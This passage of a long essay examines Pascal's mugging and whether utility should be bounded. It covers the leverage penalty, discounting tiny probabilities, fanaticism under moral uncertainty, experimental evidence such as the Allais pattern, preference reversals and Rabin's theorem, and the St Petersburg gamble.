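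This blocks the mugging because n cancels. Let p be the probability you would give the mugger's story without the penalty. The expected number of lives you save by paying is n × p/n, which is p. If p is 10^(−15), paying saves 10^(−15) of a life on average, compared with the thousandth of a life that we supposed the $5 could save through a good charity. The mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. The leverage penalty applies only to the claim that you have an extraordinary position in the universe, so unlike a penalty on hypotheses that require a lot of computation, it doesn't count against a universe merely for being large.

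The penalty becomes a problem when the mugger offers evidence. In Yudkowsky's story, the mugger's shabby clothes turn into black robes with tiny galaxies inside them, and he tears a hole in the sky. His victim still replies that this isn't enough evidence. If 3↑↑↑3 lives are at stake, the victim is applying the penalty correctly. Yudkowsky estimated that the chance of such evidence being fake could not be much below one in 10^(10^26), since a person might be hallucinating. Multiplying 1/3↑↑↑3 by 10^(10^26) still leaves a number so small that nothing anyone could see would persuade the victim that the mugger was honest.

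Yudkowsky considered two reasons why the victim might pay anyway. First, strong evidence could raise the probability to, say, 10^100/3↑↑↑3, so that paying would save 10^100 lives in expectation. The victim would then pay while practically certain that it would do no good, which Yudkowsky admitted made him "a bit nervous". Second, the victim could drop the penalty once the sky tore open. Yudkowsky compared this to a mathematician who thinks a theorem has a 50% chance of being true, and then notices an obvious lemma that implies it. People cannot work out all the consequences of their beliefs in advance, so they may have to revise even their starting probabilities.

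The first of Mennen's two criticisms of the leverage penalty was that it isn't why people refuse. His own estimate of 10^(−15) for the probability of the mugger's claim already allows for the chance that the mugger will tear open the sky and become more credible. Anyone can make that allowance before the sky tears, so limited computing power doesn't justify leaving it out. Someone who really gives the claim a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3 must think there is at most a 10^15/3↑↑↑3 chance of ever having good reason to raise it to 10^(−15).

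Mennen suggested a test of what people believe. After tearing open the sky, the mugger adds that if he is telling the truth about the lives, some unlikely claim X is also true. A third party then offers you a bet on X. Mennen expects that you would be cautious but take the bet at good enough odds, because you would think you had learned something about X. If you still considered the mugger's story almost infinitely improbable, you would have learned nothing about X.

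Mennen also took Yudkowsky's nervousness as a sign of bounded utility. If a billion expected lives don't seem worth five dollars when the probability is 10^9/3↑↑↑3, then the value of 3↑↑↑3 lives cannot be proportional to their number. That reading is fair if the payoff made Yudkowsky nervous, but he might instead have been nervous about the probability because he realised he didn't believe it.

Other LessWrong contributors raised related problems. One asked how anyone using such a penalty could learn that 10^100 future people depended on what we do now, which doesn't seem impossible to discover. Without the penalty, the problem extends beyond muggers. Any stranger might conceivably tear open the sky, so you would have to give every stranger far more than a 1/3↑↑↑3 chance of controlling 3↑↑↑3 lives, even if they never asked you for anything.

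Mennen's other criticism was that the penalty is wrong even for an ideal reasoner who values every life equally. Such a reasoner should choose a policy for all their copies before knowing which one they are. In the world where one of their 3↑↑↑3 copies meets an honest mugger, who will kill the rest if that copy refuses, a policy of paying saves nearly all of them. The reasoner doesn't need to suppose that they are the copy who meets the mugger, so they have no reason to divide by 3↑↑↑3.

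A commenter pointed out that Mennen had left out the equally populous world in which every copy meets a fraud. If h is the probability of the world with the honest mugger, f the probability of the world of frauds and N the number of copies, then a policy of paying gains about hN lives in expectation and loses fN × $5. N cancels again when the two are compared. If $5 is worth a thousandth of a life, paying is worthwhile only if h is more than a thousandth of f, and h is surely much smaller than that.

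Mennen conceded the point, then wrote a follow-up imagining still larger worlds, each of which reverses the conclusion drawn from the one before. The exchange helps the defender of unbounded utility only a little. Comparing worlds of equal size gives the same answer as the leverage penalty without adding an artificial penalty, but nobody gave a reason for leaving out the larger worlds.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

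A simpler policy is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Kaj Sotala, a contributor to LessWrong, proposed a version of this in 2015. He thought most people already ignore small enough probabilities, and he wanted a principled reason for doing so. Expected utility is attractive because good and bad luck average out over many bets, but a person makes only so many bets in a lifetime. If an outcome is so unlikely that you never expect to see it happen, the averaging argument gives you no reason to bet on it. Monton reaches a similar view from the point that we live only once. Sotala preferred this policy to bounding utility because he wanted the value of saving lives to stay proportional to their number, though he admitted that the cut-off was rather arbitrary.

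Wilkinson also discusses an argument by the philosopher Nicholas J. J. Smith. People cannot calculate probabilities with perfect precision, so any reasonable rule must allow a margin of error. Everyone agrees that we may ignore outcomes with a probability of exactly zero. With a margin of ε, we may also ignore outcomes with probabilities below ε. Wilkinson answers that the new rule needs its own margin of error, which lets us ignore anything below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually everything. Smith's preferred version sets a separate threshold for each gamble. If the gamble has finitely many outcomes, the threshold is below the probability of the least likely one. This avoids Wilkinson's regress, but it gives no protection from a mugger whose offer has only two outcomes.

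Ignoring all probabilities below a fixed threshold makes your choices depend on how you group risks. Suppose your threshold is 1 in a million, and each shift at your job carries a 1 in 2 million risk of death. You would accept each shift for a trivial bonus because you ignore the risk. Over 10,000 shifts, the risk adds up to about 1 in 200. If your employer offered you all the shifts as a single contract with the same total bonus, you would count that risk and might well refuse.

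Splitting a risk can reverse a verdict, just as combining several can. A 1.5 in a million chance of being killed on the road exceeds the threshold, but if you list death by car and death by lorry as separate outcomes, each with a probability of 0.75 in a million, you would ignore both. The philosopher Pietro Cibinel raises the related objection that some gambles consist entirely of small-probability outcomes, none of which we should ignore. In a raffle with 10 million tickets, each winning a different valuable prize, every outcome falls below the threshold, yet a free ticket is obviously worth having. People who ignore small probabilities therefore need a way to tell which ones they should not ignore.

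Kosonen examines several repairs to the rule. In one, Tail Discounting, you rank a gamble's outcomes from worst to best and ignore only the extreme ends, up to a fixed total probability. Renaming or subdividing outcomes then makes no difference, and the raffle keeps most of its value. The 10,000 shifts remain a problem because each one still looks safe on its own.

Kosonen's main objection is that people who discount small probabilities violate independence, which exposes them to a money pump. Suppose a person values money at a flat rate and the threshold is again one in a million. This person holds a ticket with a one in four chance of becoming valid. If it does, it gives a 2 in a million chance of $10 billion.

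1. Before anyone knows whether the ticket is valid, the overall chance of winning is one in 2 million, so the holder ignores it. A trader offers to exchange it for a ticket that pays $1,000 if it becomes valid, again with a one in four chance. The holder pays $1 for the exchange.
2. If the new ticket turns out to be valid, the holder has a sure $1,000. The trader offers to swap it for the 2 in a million chance of $10 billion. That chance now exceeds the threshold and has an expected value of $20,000, so the holder pays another $1.

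The holder has what they would have had without trading, minus one or two dollars. They could avoid the loss by choosing a plan at the start and sticking to it, but they would then have to refuse a swap they would prefer to make when it was offered. Kosonen considers this solution and several others, and concludes that the money pump is a difficult challenge for anyone who wants to ignore small probabilities. Her guest essay *Expected Value Fanaticism* also lists vulnerability to money pumps as an argument against fanaticism, so the problem doesn't by itself show which view is better.

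When a LessWrong reader raised the violation of independence, Sotala replied that people probably don't have coherent preferences anyway and seem to manage. He thought it better to notice circular trades when they happen and fix each one locally than to make people's preferences perfectly coherent.

Ignoring small probabilities is a reasonable way to live, but it changes what "unbounded utility" means. For von Neumann and Morgenstern, one outcome is twice as good as another, measured from the status quo, if you would accept half the probability of getting it instead. Someone who ignores small probabilities will sometimes refuse that trade. They can still believe that a trillion lives are a thousand times as valuable as a billion, but that measure of value is not a utility function in the sense of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

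### Being unsure whether utility is bounded

People who aren't sure which of these views is right might hope to compromise. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, a blog post from December 2025, restated an old claim that they can't, and that anyone who takes fanaticism at all seriously should mostly act like a fanatic. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that value is bounded, and you can choose one of three options:

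- 50,000 units of value if value is bounded
- 10 billion units of value if value is unbounded
- a one in 10^100 chance of infinite value if value is unbounded

The 10 billion units seem better than the 50,000, because the two possibilities are equally likely and the amount is much larger. If value is unbounded and you maximise its expectation, the chance of infinite value is better still, and so, by transitivity, better than the 50,000 units. Bentham's Bulldog thinks similar reasoning works even if you give fanaticism only a 1 in 10 billion chance of being right, and that it also defeats the policy of ignoring small probabilities.

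The argument does not need infinite value. Let b be your bounded candidate for a utility function, u your unbounded one, and c the probability you give to u. To combine them you need an exchange rate k between their units, which gives

(1 − c) × b + c × k × u.

This sum is unbounded whenever c and k are above zero. Making either smaller only means the mugger has to promise more.

The argument therefore depends on whether there is an exchange rate between theories of value. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't provide one. It gives no common scale for two utility functions that might each describe the same person, just as it gives none for two people's utility functions. Michael O'Connor, commenting on the post, objected that Bentham's Bulldog had treated value like apples, which we can count. Two apples and two pears don't add up to a quantity of anything until someone chooses a unit,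 and O'Connor saw no reason to think that different theories of value share one.

Bentham's Bulldog answered that the argument doesn't need a common scale, only the judgement that some very large good on the unbounded view matters more than a modest good, such as creating 10,000 happy people, on the bounded view. A tiny chance of infinite value on the unbounded view then beats both. This requires less, but the judgement still compares value across the two theories, which is the step O'Connor rejected. The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord have proposed that many moral theories share a universal scale, so the comparison may not be meaningless. But nobody has worked out where a bounded and an unbounded theory would fall on such a scale.

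In an earlier LessWrong discussion, one participant objected that this sort of calculation is circular. If you choose between two utility functions by comparing how much utility each could yield on the unbounded scale, you have already assumed that the unbounded function is correct. On the bounded scale, adopting the unbounded function yields no extra utility and leads you to pay muggers.

The claim is also harder to apply to a person's own preferences than to moral truth. You might be wrong about what is morally valuable, just as you might be wrong about a fact, so it makes sense to hedge. But if a utility function only describes the choices you would make, the weighted sum is just another candidate for your utility function, and it is unbounded. Someone who would refuse the mugger no matter how high the stakes does not have that function, however unsure they feel about whether value has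 a limit.

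## The argument that people have no utility function

Mennen's calculation derives a bound from a person's refusals only if some utility function fits their other choices. A LessWrong commenter, entirelyuseless, objected that people "do not actually have utility functions", bounded or unbounded. The commenter thought that people have partly inconsistent preferences, which they can try to make less inconsistent, and that a sensible person who tried would end up with a bounded function. Mennen accepted the objection and called it "an important point that I was ignoring".

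The reply repeats a point from an earlier comment. A longer LessWrong comment, in a discussion of artificial intelligence, makes the same point and adds that people do not value anything infinitely. But finite values alone do not prevent the mugging, since Bostrom's Pascal gives every number of happy days a finite value and still pays the mugger.

Only preferences that satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms have a utility function, so a single clear violation shows that a person has none. But a clear violation is hard to establish, because the axioms are about preferences, while experimenters observe choices, which also reflect slips, misreadings and changes of mind. For example, someone who prefers tea but absent-mindedly orders coffee has not violated an axiom.

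### The Allais pattern

The French economist Maurice Allais described the best-known violation in 1953. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used a simpler version in 1979, asking 95 people to make two hypothetical choices:

- 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain, or an 80% chance of 4,000
- a 25% chance of 3,000, or a 20% chance of 4,000

At the time, 3,000 pounds was about a month's income for a typical family. In the first choice, 80% of people took the sure 3,000. In the second, 65% took the 20% chance of 4,000, so at least 45% must have done both.

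No utility function fits that pair of choices. Let the utility of winning nothing be 0. Someone who prefers the sure 3,000 must have

u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000).

If they also prefer the 20% chance of 4,000, then

0.25 × u(3,000) < 0.2 × u(4,000),

and multiplying both sides by 4 gives

u(3,000) < 0.8 × u(4,000).

The first and last lines contradict each other whatever numbers we choose for the two utilities, and whether or not the function is bounded.

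The pattern violates the independence axiom. The second choice is a 25% chance of facing the first choice and a 75% chance of getting nothing, so anyone who prefers the sure 3,000 should also prefer the 25% chance of it. Economists call the pattern the common ratio effect, because both chances of winning shrink by the same ratio. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) illustrates the violation with the same four gambles.

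### How much of the pattern is noise

People often give different answers when asked the same question twice. The economist Graham Loomes pointed out in 2005 that this noise can produce the common ratio effect even in people who maximise expected utility, and Christina McGranaghan and colleagues developed the point in 2024. Dividing both chances of winning by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four. If the noise stays the same size, people who clearly favour 3,000 in the first choice will favour it only slightly in the second. With bell-shaped noise and identical preferences, a group that splits 80–20 on the first choice should split about 58–42 on the second. A researcher who only checked whether the two percentages differed would wrongly report a violation of expected utility.

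Noise of this kind moves the split towards 50–50 but not past it. Differences between people allow a slightly larger shift, because a few people may strongly favour the 4,000. But if each person's noise is bell-shaped and equally large in both choices, no mixture of people can lower the share choosing the 3,000 from 80% to below about 55%. Kahneman and Tversky found that the share fell to 35%.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, therefore count a violation only when the majority choice reverses. Pavlo Blavatskyy and colleagues had surveyed 143 studies and reported evidence consistent with the common ratio effect in 78% of them. When Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied their stricter test to the same studies, 41% showed the effect and 7% showed its reverse.

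McGranaghan and colleagues had tried another remedy, asking people to value the gambles instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that noise can bias valuations too. In one common model of noise, almost any pair of average valuations is compatible with expected utility theory. But when Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied their own test to the choices in McGranaghan's data, only 10% of the comparisons showed the effect and another 10% showed its reverse. Earlier researchers had mostly tested a narrow range of probabilities and prizes, and the effect weakens outside it.

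This selectiveness hardly matters for the claim that people have no utility function, because a violation counts even if it appears only with well-chosen numbers. It matters much more for judging how badly a utility function would describe someone's ordinary choices.

### Preference reversals

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported another kind of inconsistency in 1971. In a typical experiment, people choose between a gamble with a high chance of a moderate prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. They also state the smallest sum they would accept in place of each gamble. Many people choose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one.

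Suppose you choose a 90% chance of $10 over a 25% chance of $40, but price the safer gamble at $8 and the riskier one at $9. You then prefer the safer gamble to the riskier one, are indifferent between the riskier one and $9, prefer $9 to $8, and are indifferent between $8 and the safer gamble. These preferences are circular, so they violate transitivity. If you would really trade at those prices, someone could sell you the riskier gamble for $9, let you swap it for the safer one, and buy the safer one back for $8.

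Slovic and others concluded that people construct their preferences when asked, rather than holding stable ones. This claim is more radical than saying that preferences violate an axiom. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the evidence supports the claim.

Stable preferences can produce very different results in the two tasks if one task is noisier than the other. Suppose 60 people out of 100 prefer the safer gamble. They choose it 90% of the time but price it higher only 60% of the time. The other 40 prefer the riskier gamble. They choose the safer one 40% of the time and price it higher 10% of the time. Overall, people choose the safer gamble 70% of the time but price it higher only 40% of the time, although nobody's underlying preference has changed.

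O'Donoghue and colleagues collected 323 earlier experiments and 424 from two recent papers by McGranaghan's group. In roughly 70–80% of them, people looked more cautious when choosing than when valuing. But even under the strictest assumptions about noise, the results differed significantly from what stable preferences allow in only 20% of the earlier experiments and 12% of the recent ones.

The hypothesis that preferences are stable did worse in a more sensitive test. The recent experiments recorded both choices and valuations from each person, so the researchers could link them. Assuming that preferences and noise both follow bell curves, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. Choosing made people more cautious in about half of the groups and less cautious in the other half, which differs from the familiar pattern. People tended to be more cautious in choosing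 when the alternative to a sure sum was a gamble with two outcomes, but more cautious in valuing when the gamble had three.

The rejections may be due to the bell curves rather than the people. Even perfectly stable preferences would not guarantee a utility function, since a person could make both of the Allais choices every time.

### Circular choices

Preference reversals involve two different tasks. Tversky looked for circles in choices alone, in a 1969 experiment with five gambles:

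| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Tversky displayed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, so the difference between neighbouring gambles was hard to see. When comparing neighbours, many participants chose the larger prize, preferring A to B, B to C and so on. When they compared A with E, they could see the difference in the chances and chose E. Tversky used only eight participants, whom he had selected because they seemed prone to circular preferences like these.

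Each person faced the same pairs many times and did not always choose the same option, so we need a definition of transitivity that allows for varying choices. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) gives several. Under the weakest, someone who chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, must choose x over z at least half the time. The strongest also requires them to choose x over z at least as often as they make either of the other two choices.

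Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in 2011 that failing even the weakest test does not prove that anyone has circular preferences. Suppose your ranking of three options depends on your mood, and is x > y > z, y > z > x, or z > x > y a third of the time each. Each ranking is transitive, yet you choose x over y two thirds of the time, and likewise y over z and z over x. Regenwetter and colleagues re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found that much of the evidence for circular preferences was consistent with people moving between transitive rankings.

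This makes circular choice much weaker evidence than the Allais pattern. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) acknowledges "some experimental evidence against transitivity", but notes that most models of choice assume transitivity. The paper assumes it only for options that people compare on a single attribute, so the assumption doesn't cover Tversky's trade-off between chances and prizes. But someone whose ranking changes with their mood still has no single utility function. At best they have one for each mood, and they might pay the mugger in one mood and refuse in another.

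### Caution about small gambles

Many people would turn down a coin flip between losing $100 and winning $110. The usual explanation is that extra money matters less to people the more they have, so winning $110 would matter less to them than losing $100. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that this explanation has absurd consequences.

Suppose you would turn down that coin flip at any level of wealth, and that extra dollars never become more valuable to you as you get richer. Since you turn down the flip, the next $110 can add no more utility than the last $100 did. By the second assumption, the last $100 is worth at most 10/11 as much as the last $110. So if you divide all the money you have or might gain into blocks of $110, each block is worth at most 10/11 as much as the one before.

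1. Let the last block you own be worth 1. The blocks you might gain are then worth at most 10/11, (10/11)², (10/11)³ and so on. However many there are, together they are worth less than 10.
2. The blocks you might lose are worth at least 1, 1.1, 1.21 and so on. Eight of them, or $880, are worth at least 11.4.
3. You must therefore turn down a coin flip between losing $880 and winning any amount of money whatever.

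Your utility for money has a ridiculously low upper limit, since no fortune could be worth more to you than ten times your last $110. This result depends little on what you would do if you were very rich. Even if you would start accepting the small gamble once you were $10,000 richer, you would now have to turn down a coin flip between losing $1,000 and winning $2 million.

Hardly anyone who can afford to lose $1,000 would turn down that gamble, so no utility function of total wealth fits both people's caution over small gambles and their behaviour over large ones. The statistician Andrew Gelman complained in his blog post *The notion of a geocentric universe has come under criticism from Copernican astronomy* (2014) that everybody knows the declining value of money can't explain everyday caution, yet economists still use it to do so. A common alternative is that people judge gains and losses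 relative to their current position, and that losing $100 hurts more than gaining $110 pleases. A utility function might still represent such preferences, but its outcomes would have to include the person's starting wealth as well as their final wealth.

Rabin's theorem is awkward for Mennen because Rabin also infers a bound from refusals. If people turn down small gambles for some reason other than the utility of the money, they may refuse the mugger for such a reason too. But Rabin deduces that people who turn down small gambles must also turn down gambles with enormous prizes, which they don't in fact do, whereas Mennen starts from people who say they would refuse the mugger whatever he promised. Mennen's inference requires only the assumption that people weigh utilities by probabilities, but the Allais pattern calls that assumption into question.

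### Difficulty with complex gambles

Some violations may occur because gambles are hard to evaluate. Ryan Oprea tested this in a 2024 experiment by comparing each gamble with a riskless version. In the gamble, participants received the contents of one box picked at random from a hundred. In the riskless version, they received the average amount in the hundred boxes, so it had one correct value. Participants misjudged the riskless versions in much the same way as the gambles, which suggests that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is difficulty with arithmetic. Daniel Banki and colleagues objected in 2025 that many participants had misunderstood the riskless task, and that those who understood it valued the two versions differently.

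Dong and Mononen (2026), in *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk*, develop a theory in which complexity lowers the value of a gamble. They start from evidence that splitting an outcome can change what people choose. Take a chance p of winning x, and replace it with two chances of p/2, one of winning x and the other of winning very slightly less. The money at stake has hardly changed, but the gamble now has one more outcome to think about. In their model, the value of a gamble is

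V = EU − c,

where c is a cost that depends on the probabilities but not on the prizes. In one version, it depends only on the number of possible outcomes.

A penalty of this kind can explain the Allais pattern. Suppose every 1,000 pounds is worth 1, and any gamble with two possible outcomes has a penalty of 0.5. The sure 3,000 is worth 3, while the 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 3.2 − 0.5 = 2.7. In the second choice, both options have the penalty. The 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the 25% chance of 3,000 is worth 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. So someone could make both popular choices while valuing every pound equally.

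Whether this person has a utility function depends on what the cost represents. If they want a simple life and would rather not own complicated gambles, the cost is part of their preferences, which violate independence. If they are only bad at evaluating complicated gambles, they may have a utility function that they follow imperfectly. Dong and Mononen do not test this experimentally, but they cite field evidence that people buy simple two-outcome gambles even when cheaper gambles that are at least as good are available, and anyone who does this knowingly must value simplicity for its own sake.

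The theory does not explain why people refuse the mugger. His offer has only two possible outcomes, so the penalty for its complexity stays the same however large the prize is. If utility is unbounded, a large enough prize will always outweigh that penalty.

### Describing outcomes more finely

Another way to save the utility function is to describe the outcomes in more detail. Winning nothing is worse if you turned down a sure 3,000, because you regret your choice. Suppose this regret has a utility of −2, and every 1,000 pounds is again worth 1. The 80% chance of 4,000 is then worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 2 = 2.8, which is less than the 3 you get for certain. In the second choice, you would probably have won nothing either way, so there is less to regret. If we leave regret out, the 20% chance of 4,000 is better. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* makes this precise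 by letting utility depend on what would have happened under the other choice. When outcomes are described this way, the Allais pattern no longer violates independence.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* accepts many such explanations, including ones based on fairness and attitudes to risk. It also applies the idea to Ellsberg's paradox, in which an urn contains 100 red balls and 200 that are green or blue in unknown proportions. Offered a £1,000 prize for a correct bet, many people would rather bet on red than on green, but would rather bet on "green or blue" than on "red or blue". The first preference implies that they think red is more likely than green, and the second implies the opposite. The textbook suggests that people may simply prefer to know the odds, perhaps because this saves them the effort of working out what to believe. That would be another reason to refuse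 the mugger, who offers no known odds.

The same method can explain away apparently circular preferences. In the comments on Qiaochu Yuan's LessWrong post *Against utility functions*, one participant asked what would count as a truly circular preference in real life. Someone who wants a relationship whenever he is single, and wants to be single whenever he is in a relationship, may only be expressing a preference for variety. Another participant gave the example of a robot car designed to drive as far as possible, which needs fuel when its tank is empty but not when it is full. A clearer case would be someone who repeatedly pays to swap an apple for an orange and back without eating either, though even he might be doing it because he finds it funny.

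Sensible redescription has limits. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of an offer of £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. You only have to say "181 and 457", but you don't, because you can't work it out in time. Or suppose you go to the shop for soap and forget to buy it. It would be perverse to conclude that you didn't want the £100 or the soap.

### A function that fits everything

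According to one popular reply on LessWrong, everyone has a utility function, however they behave. Your function assigns 1 to every possible history of the universe in which you do what you actually do, and 0 to every other history, so you always choose the action with the higher utility.

Critics on the site call this the Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function, after the man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. Nobody can calculate it until you have acted, so it can't predict your choices or help you make them. It is also not a utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, because it doesn't measure how you rank the outcomes of a gamble. If you accept a coin flip for $100, it assigns 1 both to the history in which you win and to the one in which you lose, even though you would rather win.

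Using a utility function whose values are all 0 or 1 would also make the question of a bound meaningless, because everybody's utility would then be bounded, even that of a fanatic who gives his wallet to every mugger he meets. To ask usefully whether someone's utility is bounded, we have to fix the description of the outcomes before looking at the person's choices, and include only differences the person cares about.

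### Approximate utility functions

A better reply is that a utility function can describe people approximately. Physicists use models that ignore air resistance, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues more generally that a model should identify robust patterns but need not get every detail right. In the discussion of artificial intelligence mentioned earlier, one participant agreed that people do not have utility functions but still thought it worth looking for the function that best approximated what people wanted. The participant worried that even the best approximation might not be very close.

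No utility function fits the Allais choices exactly, but one can fit if the probabilities are adjusted slightly. Suppose the utility of 4,000 is 1 and that of 3,000 is 0.85, which makes a sure 3,000 better than an 80% chance of 4,000. In the second choice, if you treat the 25% chance of 3,000 as 24% and the 20% chance of 4,000 as 21%, the expected utilities are 0.204 and 0.21, so you choose the gamble on 4,000. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) finds that, in one version of the paradox, adjusting probabilities by 0.02 is enough to reconcile the choices with an approximate independence axiom. This result holds only for the four gambles in that version, and other gambles may produce larger discrepancies.

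An approximation this rough is no use for Pascal's mugging. An error of 0.02 is 200 trillion times as large as the one in 10 quadrillion chance that Bostrom's Pascal gave the mugger of being honest. If a utility function only approximates people's ordinary choices, even a close fit leaves open whether it has a bound. The bounded function used earlier for lives saved is so nearly linear up to 10,000 lives that no experiment on people could distinguish it from a linear one. Yet the two functions imply different choices when a mugger is very unlikely to be honest but promises enough. The only evidence about the bound is what people say or do about extreme cases.

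### Whether the idea misleads people

In *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, Kaj Sotala accepts that an extremely complicated utility function could in principle model a person. But many other models are possible, and Sotala thinks this one encourages false assumptions about people. He quotes the philosopher Tim van Gelder to argue that it leaves out the motives that make an outcome valuable to someone, how values change over time, and the process of deliberation.

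As an alternative, Sotala describes decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. Suppose you can choose an option that gains or loses 200, or a riskier one that gains or loses 500, depending on which of two events happens. Your attention moves back and forth between the events. Each time you think about one, you lean a little more towards the option that does better if it happens, and you act once you are leaning far enough. For an important decision you require a stronger leaning, so you deliberate longer. Unlike a utility function alone, the theory can therefore address how long a choice takes and why the same person chooses differently on different days.

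A reader replied that economists use a simple model of rational choice to predict successfully much of what people do, such as buying less of something when its price rises. Sotala conceded that a utility function can be a useful simplification and said he should have mentioned it. Another reader had wondered why nobody was getting rich by running money pumps on inconsistent people, and answered that most people turn down clever-looking offers because they suspect a trick. That habit protects them from losses without making their preferences more consistent, and it probably protects them from Pascal's mugger too.

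In *Against utility functions*, Yuan is concerned with ethics. He considers utility functions an occasionally useful metaphor at best, and worries about people who think they know their own utility function and then say or do bizarre things because of it. He also argued that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem relies on hidden assumptions that an agent knows probabilities and utilities with perfect precision, can calculate with them in time to act, and makes one plan for all eternity. A critic answered that an agent must meet these requirements to choose by consulting an explicit utility function, but that the theorem doesn't need them. The critic is right about the theorem, but Bostrom's Pascal, who loses his wallet because he has decided that happy days are his utility, makes the kind of mistake Yuan had in mind.

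### In what sense people lack a utility function

Sotala's and Yuan's arguments count mainly against the idea that people have a utility function in their heads and consult it when they choose. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not imply that they do.

The Allais pattern is the strongest evidence that people have no utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, at least for people who make both choices deliberately and care only about the money. Preference reversals are further evidence if noise doesn't explain them, but Tversky's circular preferences add little. Rabin's theorem rules out a utility function for total wealth, but not one for gains and losses.

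People might instead have a utility function in the sense that they would follow one if they stopped making mistakes. If Oprea is right about what his experiment shows, some of the violations are errors that people would want to correct. But one commenter on Yuan's post pointed out that plenty of intelligent people stand by their choices after seeing how those choices violate the axioms. These people have no utility function in this sense either, unless they are responding to something, such as regret, that should be included in the description of the outcomes.

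The commenter's objection to Mennen therefore succeeds against the claim that ordinary people already have bounded utility functions. But people who would refuse the mugger whatever the stakes can't use it to defend the belief that their utility is unbounded, because that refusal rules out an unbounded function no matter how inconsistent their other choices are.

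## Whether the axioms of rational choice force a bound

Unbounded utility conflicts with attractive principles of rational choice once gambles can have infinitely many possible outcomes. If we have to accept those principles, people who try to make their preferences consistent must end up with a bounded utility function, however they feel about enormous numbers. Mennen thought this conflict was a more fundamental reason to believe in a bound than people's refusal to pay the mugger, but he left it out of his 2017 argument because he expected concrete examples to be more convincing.

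### The St Petersburg gamble

Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. You win $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Your expected winnings are

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is more than any finite sum. Someone who cared only about expected winnings would pay any price to play, even though the gamble pays $4 or less three times out of four.

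Nicolaus Bernoulli raised a version of this problem in 1713. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* quotes a 1728 letter in which the mathematician Gabriel Cramer offered two solutions. The first was a bound, since more money would give him no more pleasure beyond 10 or 20 million coins. The second was a curve that flattens without reaching a limit. If the value of money is the square root of its amount, Cramer's version of the gamble, which paid half as much, is worth only about 2.9 coins. Ten years later, Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli proposed a logarithmic curve in the St Petersburg journal that gave the gamble its name.

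In 1934 Karl Menger pointed out that a flattening curve solves the problem only for these prizes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with prizes of $10², $10⁴, $10⁸, $10¹⁶ and so on. If utility is the base-10 logarithm of the prize, their utilities are 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the expected utility is again 1 + 1 + 1 + …. The same construction works for any utility function without an upper limit, because for every n, some outcome has a utility of at least 2ⁿ, and you can make it the prize for heads on the nth flip.

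It doesn't work for a bounded function, because an average can't exceed the upper limit of the numbers averaged. Someone with the function n/(n + 10,000), used earlier for happy days, would be roughly indifferent between 13 happy days for certain and a St Petersburg gamble that pays in happy days.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who offers the gamble is lying, since no bank has unlimited funds. If the bank holds 10¹⁰⁰ dollars, the gamble is worth only about $332. But Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson replied that the problem remains if you give the offer any probability above zero of being genuine. Any positive fraction of an infinite amount is infinite, so every option that leaves you a chance of playing has infinite expected utility.

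### What von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves out

None of this contradicts the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes. Bostrom's Pascal can satisfy its four axioms for all such gambles and still have an unbounded utility function. The theorem doesn't determine how he should rank the St Petersburg gamble. It doesn't even guarantee that he will rank two gambles with infinitely many outcomes by their expected utilities when both expected utilities are finite.

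The Stanford Encyclopedia entry nevertheless lists von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms among those that entail a bound. That is right only if the axioms also apply to gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Suppose they do, and that the prizes have utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on. The St Petersburg gamble must then have some finite utility V. By independence, we can split off the first n prizes, each of which contributes 1:

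V = n + Vₙ/2ⁿ

Here Vₙ is the utility of the gamble that remains if the first n flips are all tails. It must be positive, unless a gamble can be worse than every prize it might yield. So V is greater than n. This holds for every n, so V can't be finite, and the utility function must be bounded.

### Savage's theorem and his seventh axiom

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities for granted. Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences between acts, where an act is any rule that attaches a consequence to each possible state of the world. For example, a bet on a horse attaches a prize to the states in which the horse wins and a loss to the others. Savage used seven axioms, and *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains that the first six are enough to give a person a utility function for acts with finitely many consequences.

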